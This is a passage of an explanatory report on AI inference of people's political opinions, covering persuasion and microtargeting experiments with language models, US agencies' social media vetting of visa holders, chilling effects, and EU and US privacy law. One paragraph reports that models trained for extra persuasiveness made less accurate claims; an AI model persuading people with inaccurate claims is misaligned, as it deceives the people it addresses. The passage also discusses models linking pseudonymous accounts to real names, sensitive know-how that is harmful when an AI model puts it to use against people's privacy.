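Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Even within the audience an advertiser has picked, Facebook's software shows each ad to the users predicted to respond. The people who saw the extraverted ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the introverted one, which could explain some of the sales. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to produce their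 finding that each ad did better with the audience it was designed for. The reply is plausible, but only random assignment could settle the question. The ads also sold make-up and phone games, and people hold political opinions more firmly than preferences between games, so the results may not apply to political ads.

### Tailored messages against one good message

A campaign that doesn't tailor its messages can still test several and send everyone the best one. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared microtargeting with this approach in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. The first group saw only neutral facts. The second saw the messages that, based on earlier tests, were predicted to work best on people of their age, gender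 and party. The third saw messages picked at random from the same set, and the fourth saw the messages that had done best overall.

When every message was about the same policy, targeting shifted opinion at least 70% more than the alternatives did, on average. For example, if an untargeted message moved opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale, a targeted one would move it by about 5. The advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, immigration, and it was smaller in a second experiment, where the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to discuss.

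Targeting people by several attributes worked no better than targeting them by one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", meaning targeting on combinations of traits. This should reassure people who worry about detailed psychological profiles, but it is less reassuring about political inference, because these tools try to supply a single attribute, such as party.

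Tappin's team chose among ready-made ads, but a language model can write a new message for each reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 8,587 people, who reported their own age, politics and other details. As an example, the University of Oxford (2024) said the message for a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree would be very different from the one for a religious, conservative man of 61.

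The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points for the effect of tailoring. A small benefit from tailoring is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. The model also had the participants' own answers, whereas a campaign relying on inferred traits would have some of them wrong.

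Other experiments have had mostly similar results. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four AI persuasion strategies and found that all four changed attitudes, but customised messages did little better than a single generic one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models talk with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, but these methods also made their claims less accurate.

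Two studies found more support for tailoring. Simchon and colleagues found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that political ads matched to readers' personalities worked somewhat better than ads that weren't. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than humans when it had details about its opponent, including political affiliation, but its lead was not statistically significant without them. That study compared GPT-4 with human debaters, whereas the much larger 2025 experiment compared personalised and generic AI directly, so its average gain of under a point is the better estimate for current methods.

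Inference errors would reduce that gain further. Suppose a message gains g points when the guess about the reader is right and loses h points when it is wrong, both compared with a generic message. If p is the share of correct guesses, then

average gain from tailoring = p × g − (1 − p) × h

If g and h are both 2 points, tailoring messages with a tool that is right about 77% of people, roughly what the 2013 Likes study implies, gains 1.1 points. With a tool that is right about 57%, as in the laboratory study of faces, tailoring gains 0.3. Both are gains, so persuasion doesn't require very accurate inference. By the same formula, tailoring may backfire if a mismatched message offends people more than a matched one pleases them.

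All these political experiments asked paid participants for their opinions, usually right after they read the message. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose. The paid-participant experiments also leave out some harmful uses of targeting. For example, someone who wants to send the wrong polling date to one party's supporters needs to know who those supporters are, but doesn't need to tailor an argument.

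### What US agencies look for online

The best-documented recent case of a government searching social media for political opinions is in the United States. Much of the detail comes from the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other unions filed against the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The complaint presents one side's case, but quotes government announcements, diplomatic cables, spending records and officials' sworn testimony from an earlier trial.

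The news site Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department had begun using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". In June the department told all applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and in December it extended the rule to H-1B skilled workers and their dependants. In an internal cable, it told consular officers to look for hostility towards American culture, government or institutions, and to consider refusing people whose posts showed political activism. The department also said all 55 million US visa holders were subject to continuous vetting.

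The reported extension to foreign journalists in 2026 is less certain. Prokerala's *US defends wider social media visa checks* attributes it to an internal memo that the department would not confirm or deny.

The immigration benefits agency, USCIS, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the complaint, guidance from March 2026 lets its officers deny a green card over political opinions. One example in the training materials was a post showing a map of Israel with the name replaced by "Palestine".

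The table shows what the agencies have bought under contract, using spending records cited by UAW and details from Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) and YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). ICE is the immigration enforcement agency.

| Product or contractor | Agency | Value | Advertised or requested function |
|---|---|---|---|
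| Amivero | ICE | Up to $8.2 million over three years | Monitor posts about ICE and report criticism daily |
| Zignal Labs | ICE | $5.7 million over five years | Analyse more than 8 billion posts a day |
| Fivecast ONYX | ICE | $4.2 million | Track changes in emotion and rate a person's "risk" |
| Penlink Tangles | ICE | $2.3 million | Identify faces, rate the sentiment of posts, keep watch lists |
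| Dataminr | State Department | $2.8 million | Follow social media and news |

These are sellers' descriptions and agencies' requests, so they don't show how well the products work or how staff use them. The Amivero order lists an average of 15 full-time staff. If each of them read a post every ten seconds for eight hours, they would read about 43,000 posts a day, or one in every 185,000 that Zignal says it analyses. At this scale, software has to choose almost everything staff see, so its errors have a large influence even when a person makes the final decision.

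ICE says the monitoring is for safety. Biddle reported for The Intercept that ICE's 2025 procurement documents cited rising threats to its staff but also called for monitoring "negative" discussion of the agency. According to YAC News, the Department of Homeland Security denies trying to suppress speech or conducting mass surveillance, and ICE's privacy assessment says its searches use threat-based keywords. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found contractors compile dossiers on people they flag, including names, workplaces and Social Security numbers when available.

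Such monitoring has covered both sides of politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), a policy article calling for a ban on mass sentiment analysis by police, describes a US Postal Service programme from 2021. The programme used AI tools to follow posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G, including posts by right-leaning accounts.

### Stated opinions and inferred ones

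Nearly all of this record concerns opinions that people had stated. Officials testified that using the phrases "Free Palestine" or "From the river to the sea", or calling for an arms embargo on Israel, could count against a visa holder. Analysts concluded in a report that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa and agents arrested him. In October 2025 the department announced that it had revoked six people's visas over their comments on the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and published examples of those comments.

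These cases required searching and reading, but no prediction of hidden views. The search may have been fairly simple too. The analysts who examined student protesters started with thousands of names from their superiors, and an ICE intelligence official testified that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel.

Following someone's emotions and topics for months, as ICE asked its contractor to do, goes further than rating one post as negative, because it could produce a picture of their politics that no single post states. Focal News' *ICE Contractors Authorized to Track Social Media in Real Time* (2026) reports that contractors may also build psychological profiles. A May 2025 cable told consular officers checking people bound for Harvard University to consider whether a private account, or no account at all, suggested evasiveness.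 A lack of public posts is weak evidence of evasiveness, since people have many ordinary reasons to keep an account private.

None of these contracts, cables or cases shows an agency predicting someone's party or ideology from their taste in music, their face or their holiday photos. Agencies may do so in secret, but they have less reason to when so many people state their opinions openly and an officer can quote a post in a file more easily than a probability. Here, agencies appear to use AI mostly for the cheap reading and searching described earlier.

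### The unions' lawsuit

The unions sued in October 2025, arguing that the monitoring punishes people for particular viewpoints and violates the First Amendment. Law360 reported that the government replied that the unions lacked standing, the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue.

On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected that argument and allowed the case to continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, the ruling was about standing and jurisdiction. EFF (2026), the digital rights group whose lawyers help represent the unions, called it a victory, but the court has not yet decided whether the programme is lawful or whether the complaint's allegations are all true.

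Government agents arrested and detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a student who had co-written an opinion article about Gaza, and Mohsen Mahdawi, a campus protester. Immigration judges later ended the deportation proceedings against both because the government had not met its burden of proof.

### Self-censorship

The unions' argument about harm depends largely on people who stopped speaking even though they never faced any action. Each union surveyed its members. More than 1,000 United Auto Workers members responded, and only the 770 who already knew about the monitoring continued the survey.

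| UAW respondents who knew of the monitoring | Number | Changed their social media activity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 770 | 471 (61%) |
| Noncitizens | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| Everyone else | 513 | 254 (50%) |

Of the 770 union members, 384 had held back from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted an account. These changes most often involved criticism of the Trump administration or Israel. Another 27 had made a private account public, mostly because they feared being penalised for keeping it private. Some members, especially citizens, said the policy had made them more active in the union.

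These percentages shouldn't be applied to all noncitizens, or even to all members of the union, which represents about 120,000 workers in higher education alone. The respondents chose to take part, people who had changed their behaviour had more reason to answer, and the union was gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The survey also relies on people's own accounts of what they did. Still, hundreds of people described specific changes, enough to show that the monitoring and the publicity around it affected some of them.

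In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) measured behaviour instead, comparing monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell from about 3 million a month to 2.2 million within two months, and groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar fall. The method didn't rely on readers remembering or admitting anything, but everyone heard the news at once, so there was no unaffected group of readers for comparison. Interest in terrorism also changes with events, and views had been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the period. Because the study measured reading, people may react differently when deciding whether to speak.

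In *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016), 255 participants read an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes and said how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. A randomly chosen group was first reminded that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them, but only if they considered surveillance justified. The results suggest that monitoring discourages minority opinions most, but the sample was small, the effect appeared in one subgroup, and the study measured only what people said they would do.

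Punishment doesn't always silence people. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) examined more than 300 million tweets from the years when Saudi Arabia was imprisoning prominent critics. The prisoners posted less criticism after their release, but their followers posted more. The arrests had drawn attention to their causes. But followers of a famous dissident are unusually committed. A student who depends on a visa risks more by joining in and would gain a smaller audience.

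Nobody seems to have tested what happens when people fear inference as well as searches for stated views. People who fear a search know roughly what to delete. If they also believe a model can work out their politics from likes and photos, they no longer know, and might leave a platform altogether or decide that being careful is pointless. In either case, exaggerated accounts of what these models can do may discourage people from speaking.

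### Is any of this new?

A sceptic can point out that Americans' politics were never very private. About 30 states register voters by party, and in many of them campaigns, journalists or even the public can get the list. For everyone else, companies predict each person's party from records such as age, neighbourhood, race and which primaries the person voted in, and sell campaigns voter files with these scores. *Hacking the Electorate* (Hersh, 2015) found that campaigns depend mainly on these public records and have a much less accurate picture of voters in states that don't record party or race.

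This objection is strong for an American campaign. Where party registration is public, the campaign can look up a named voter's party in an official record instead of using a model to guess it from their posts. Elsewhere, the campaign already has a score predicting the voter's party. Tailoring a message to inferred traits also seems to add little to a good general message, so AI inference probably changes American campaign persuasion less than its publicity suggests.

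The objection is much weaker outside that setting. A voter file lists names and addresses, so it can't help anyone who wants to know the politics of a pseudonymous account. The New York Times (2026) reported in February that the Department of Homeland Security wanted social media companies to expose accounts critical of ICE. A language model that links pseudonymous accounts to real names, as in the tests by Lermen and colleagues, could make that request unnecessary.

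Foreign students and visa applicants aren't in American voter files. The files record voters' party, but the officials in these cases were looking for opinions on particular subjects, which party predicts poorly. A registered Democrat, for example, may hold any view on Gaza or immigration enforcement.

In some countries people keep their support for the opposition secret because it is dangerous. In 2004 the Venezuelan government of Hugo Chávez circulated the names of several million people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove him. For *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list to household surveys. They found that after the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. A government able to infer opposition could draw up a similar list without any signatures,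 though it would contain many more mistakes.

Small actors are another partial exception. A landlord or an abusive relative can look up someone's party in states that open their voter registration lists to the public. Other states legally limit who may use the lists, and companies that sell predicted scores deal mostly with campaigns and other organisations. But a small actor can use a general model on one person's posts for very little money, without a contract with a data vendor.

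### When the guess is wrong

Inaccurate tools can still do harm. When a view is rare, most of the people a tool flags may not hold it, as in the earlier example. Visa vetting covers far more people than that example. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of people without the targeted view, and few of the 55 million visa holders held it, about half a million people would come under suspicion by mistake.

Many people whom a model labelled as radicals would never know why a visa was late or an interview went badly. Those who did find out would struggle to defend themselves, because it is harder to disprove a belief than to show that they didn't write a post or that it was quoted out of context. Denying the belief may also be taken as a sign of radicalism.

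Errors will probably also affect some groups more than others. When a model finds no direct clue to a person's views, it relies on what it has learned about similar people. A student who posts in Arabic, or lives in a neighbourhood known for supporting one party, is then more likely to be mislabelled than someone with the same opinions but a different background. The guesses based on neighbourhood in the smartphone study were a mild example of this.

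A person who checks the output can catch some of these mistakes, but that only helps if they are willing to act on what they find. Before Öztürk's arrest, a senior State Department official warned colleagues that there was no evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism in her case, according to court records quoted by UAW. The department revoked her visa anyway. This did not require an AI error, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

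## Legal protection of inferred political opinions

Suppose a company copies public posts by a million people, has a language model guess which party each person supports, and sells the list of names and parties to anyone. A few people wrote "I vote Green", but most wrote about parking, food or their children. Whether the company has broken the law depends mostly on where the people on the list live.

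Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive facts, such as a person's health or religion, and leave companies freer to use ordinary data. Inference complicates this distinction because the company starts with ordinary data, such as a complaint about parking, and ends up with a fact that may be protected.

### Solove's argument and a narrower view

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that AI undermines these laws in two ways. Most require companies to tell people what data they collect, and many also require some form of consent. Solove calls the control this gives people "a complete farce" if companies can then infer things that people never agreed to share. In the example, people knew that strangers could read their posts, but nobody asked them whether a company could infer their politics.

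Solove also objects to the lists of sensitive data and thinks it is becoming nearly impossible to decide what belongs on them. If a list covers only openly political data, companies can infer people's politics from other data. Expanding it to everything that might hint at someone's politics could bring in restaurant bills and cinema tickets, and the special rules would then apply to almost all data.

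This part of the argument depends on how much ordinary data reveals. Solove writes that researchers inferred party affiliation from Likes correctly 85% of the time, but that figure is an AUC, which implies that about 77% of individuals were classified correctly. Solove also says that purchases, restaurants and entertainment can reveal political beliefs, but GPT-4o inferred political views much less accurately from debates about music and films than from political debates. If most everyday data is only a weak clue, the list of sensitive data need not cover all of it. The objection about consent is stronger, because people have not agreed to have their views guessed, whether the guesses are right or wrong.

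Quinn and Malgieri (2021), in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, propose a narrower definition, based mainly on what a company is trying to do with data but also covering sensitive uses it could reasonably foresee. A supermarket's receipts would be ordinary data while it uses them to restock shelves, and sensitive once it uses them to guess how customers vote. The company selling the list would clearly be handling sensitive data, whatever information its model had used. The drawback is that regulators have to find out what companies are doing, and a company can collect data for one purpose and analyze it with a better model years later.

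### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Processing includes collecting, analysing and selling data. One exception is for explicit consent, and another lets political parties and other non-profit bodies with political aims handle data about their own members and regular contacts.

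The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has decided that data can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The leading case is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

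The case was difficult because Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits a fact that someone has to deduce, while "concerning" suggests a closer link between the data and the fact. The CJEU decided that Article 9 covers indirect disclosure for both kinds of data, because a narrower reading would weaken the protection.

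The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, but the final ruling mentions only sexual orientation. The reasoning should apply more easily to political opinions, because the GDPR already protects data "revealing" them, a broader word than "concerning", which it uses for sexual orientation. *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's commentary on Inside Privacy, also interprets the judgment as covering political views.

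It is less clear how strongly data must indicate a political opinion to be protected. A partner's name usually reveals someone's sexual orientation, but a complaint about parking is weak evidence of how they vote. *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned data that Meta collected about its users' visits to other websites and apps. The CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR applies if the processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed", and gave no minimum probability. The prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. A company therefore could not defend a list of inferred political opinions by showing that its model is often wrong.

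The missing threshold matters more to a company that stores posts about parking and never analyses them than to one that labels people by political party, because a list of names with a party next to each is already data about political opinions.

The Austrian postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data, and sold the results for targeted advertising. Austrian courts treated the estimates as sensitive data. One man, upset that the company had linked him with a particular party, sued for €1,000, although it had not passed on the estimate about him. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if it harmed them, though the harm need not be serious.

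### Posts that people have made public

The company's best defence is an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". In C-252/21, the CJEU interpreted this exception narrowly. Visiting a political website does not make the visit public. Pressing a Like or Share button on another site makes that action public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, for instance in their settings, to let an unlimited number of people see it. Facebook Likes were visible to everyone by default in 2013, so many users had probably not made theirs public under this test.

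Someone who deliberately keeps an open account and writes "I vote Green" has clearly published a political opinion. If a company instead infers the politics of someone who has only complained about parking, it could argue that it used only public posts. The person could reply that the exception for published data covers the posts but not an opinion they never expressed. The Court of Justice has not decided this exact question.

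A later ruling, in case C-446/21 (2024), concerned Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned being gay at a public event. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for personalised advertising. Chrysostomides' *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21*, a law firm's summary, adds that a social network cannot use all the data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. If stating a fact in public does not allow a company to use other data about it, an opinion that someone has never stated is even harder to treat as public.

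Even for the Green voter, the company would need a legal basis to process the data. Without consent, it would probably rely on "legitimate interest", and would have to show that the processing was strictly necessary and that people's rights did not outweigh that interest. It would also normally have to tell everyone on the list about the processing within a month. It might meet these requirements for a study of public debate, but would be very unlikely to for a list sold to employers.

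The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it probably does not cover someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour's politics out of curiosity. It covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but collecting fines from them can be difficult. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The American company, which had built a face search engine from public photos, replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

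### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. A draft that leaked beforehand would have limited the protection of political opinions to data that reveal them directly. That would have undone much of the ruling in C-184/20, and Article 9 would not have covered posts about parking, even if political opinions could be inferred from them. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

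The published version would add an exception for sensitive data, including political views, that ends up in AI training sets, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and to remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers. The exception could protect a developer whose training data happened to include political posts, but not a company that sets out to list people's political parties.

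None of this was law by 19 November 2026, when a coalition was still appealing to EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, had agreed its position a month earlier (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It still has to reach an agreement with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed many changes. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, analysed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone in its *Ranking* (2026). For now, Article 9 and the Court's rulings on it still apply.

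### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR for some systems. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned the sale and use of biometric categorisation systems that infer individual people's political opinions from their biometric data. The ban also covers inferring race, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

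The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The numbers that software extracts from a face fit this definition. If the company ran profile pictures through a classifier like the one in Kosinski's 2021 study and recorded a party for each person, it would break the ban, even if those people had consented or the classifier was inaccurate.

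A model that reads posts is different, because an opinion about parking is not a physical characteristic. Writing style might count as a behavioural characteristic, but the model in the example guesses mainly from what people write about. The table applies the two laws to four ways of guessing people's politics, assuming that a company does the guessing without consent.

| Method | AI Act ban | Article 9 of the GDPR |
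|---|---|---|
| Scoring each person's face | Applies | Applies |
| Reading each person's posts | Does not apply | Applies, unless the person has made the opinion public |
| Using the truck or porch in each person's photo | Probably does not apply | Applies, unless the person has made the opinion public |
| Estimating a crowd's politics from faces, without scoring anyone individually | Probably does not apply | Depends on whether the company can identify people |

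The line between the first and third methods is hard to enforce when a multimodal model makes the guess. The model processes the face and the truck together, and its explanation may not reflect what influenced the guess. A regulator could test whether faces matter by covering them and checking whether the guesses change, much as researchers did with the Danish candidates' collars.

The Act also exempts systems that researchers build and use solely for science, and people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some sorting by police. The Act's preamble gives the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, which is very different from guessing how the people in them vote. The ban probably also does not cover selling a general model that could guess politics from a face, if the seller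 does not offer it for that purpose. The company that uses it that way would be responsible.

The stricter treatment of faces makes more sense as a response to how hard it is for people to hide their faces in public than as a conclusion from the evidence on accuracy. No test has shown that faces reveal more about politics than posts do.

### Limits on political advertising

A party might buy the company's list to choose who sees its ads. The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, allows an advertiser to use personal data to target online political ads only under three main conditions:

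- the advertiser collected the data from the person concerned
- the person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- the targeting does not involve profiling based on the sensitive data in Article 9

The list meets none of the regulation's conditions. A party with its supporters' consent could still target ads to them by age or postcode, but not by a guess about their politics. The regulation also bans targeting people more than a year below voting age, and it largely exempts parties' newsletters to their members and subscribers.

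The company could still sell the list to an employer or landlord without breaching this regulation, because neither is placing a political ad. The targeting rules do not cover leaflets or canvassers either, so a party that used the list to choose which doors to knock on would be bound only by the GDPR. The regulation addresses ad targeting, for which the evidence of harm is fairly weak, since tailored messages did little better than a good general one in most experiments.

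Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than apply the rules. This prevents targeting on their services, but it also stops small parties from reaching voters there with ordinary ads.

### Public posts in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the company would be in a much stronger position there, though some narrower laws could still apply. If it sold the list to employers for screening job applicants, it might count as a credit reporting agency, which must take reasonable steps to be accurate and let people dispute mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices. In 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive facts inferred from people's movements, including their political activities. Those people had not chosen to publish their movements, so a similar case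 about public posts would be harder to make.

About 20 states have general privacy laws. Most give extra protection to data about religion, health and sexual orientation but not political opinions. The laws also differ in how they cover inferences. According to StateScoop, speakers at a 2026 panel said that rights to delete data and definitions of sensitive data often exclude information that companies infer.

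Colorado is an exception because it has a category of "sensitive data inferences", described in IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, but the category does not include political opinions. For example, a company that infers someone's religion from location data showing a visit to a mosque may have to delete that inference within hours, but it could keep a guess that the person votes Democrat.

California treats inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes. Public posts are exempt, as they are in most states, but in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose inferences on request even when they come from public information. Californians could therefore ask a company which party it had linked them to and tell it to stop selling that inference, but only if they know the company exists.

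Getting a company to delete its guess about someone's politics may not help for long, because the company or a competitor can run the model again for half a cent as long as the person's posts are online. *Brokering Safety*, an article discussed in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, argues that privacy law gives individuals an impossible task when data brokers can reconstruct what people have removed.

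People who sue in American courts must also show a concrete injury, but *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points out that an inference can affect someone without any clear moment at which the harm occurs. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses to claim damages for the error. Someone whom a company wrongly lists as a Republican might likewise have no case until the company sells the list, and would then still have to persuade a court that the label was harmful.

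A law against selling such lists might also violate the First Amendment. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, Volokh (2000) argued that a right to control information about oneself is largely a right to stop other people from speaking. On this view, the company may sell its opinion of people based on what they publish, just as a journalist could. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. But the Vermont law singled out certain speakers and messages, so a broader privacy law might survive.

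It may be easier to restrict what buyers do with lists of people's inferred political views. The District of Columbia bans discrimination based on party affiliation, and California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities. These rules apply no matter how an employer learned or guessed someone's politics. The main federal law against employment discrimination does not cover political views.

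### What Congress was considering in 2026

The government could be one of the company's customers. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for law enforcement. It also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover the student visa holders whose posts officials searched.

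Buying data also lets agencies avoid some of the legal steps they would need to demand it. Senator Ron Wyden said in 2026 that information about Americans' political activities was available "for pennies on the open market", according to Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic*. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, cite 30 publicly known federal awards for such data, totaling about $86 million. They estimate that the government spends hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars a year, but the true figure is not public.

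Wyden and three other members of Congress from both parties first introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021 to restrict these purchases. The House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not. If a law like this exempted information that people had published themselves, it might not stop an agency from buying the company's list.

In June 2026, Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that many protections had relied on the high cost of surveillance, which is practical obscurity applied to the state (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*). His testimony called for strong safeguards before governments adopt powerful AI tools (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

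Some recent federal proposals would extend privacy law to inferred data, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*. The article argues that this is not enough, because people cannot foresee what a model will be able to infer from their data, and recommends also regulating the ability to make sensitive inferences. That would be hard to apply to general models, because they guess someone's politics using the same knowledge they use to answer ordinary questions about politics.

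In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower ban on mass sentiment analysis, which would apply to any police force that receives federal money. It would stop a police department from running a company's model on everyone in a city, but the department could still buy the finished results from the company unless the wording covered those too.
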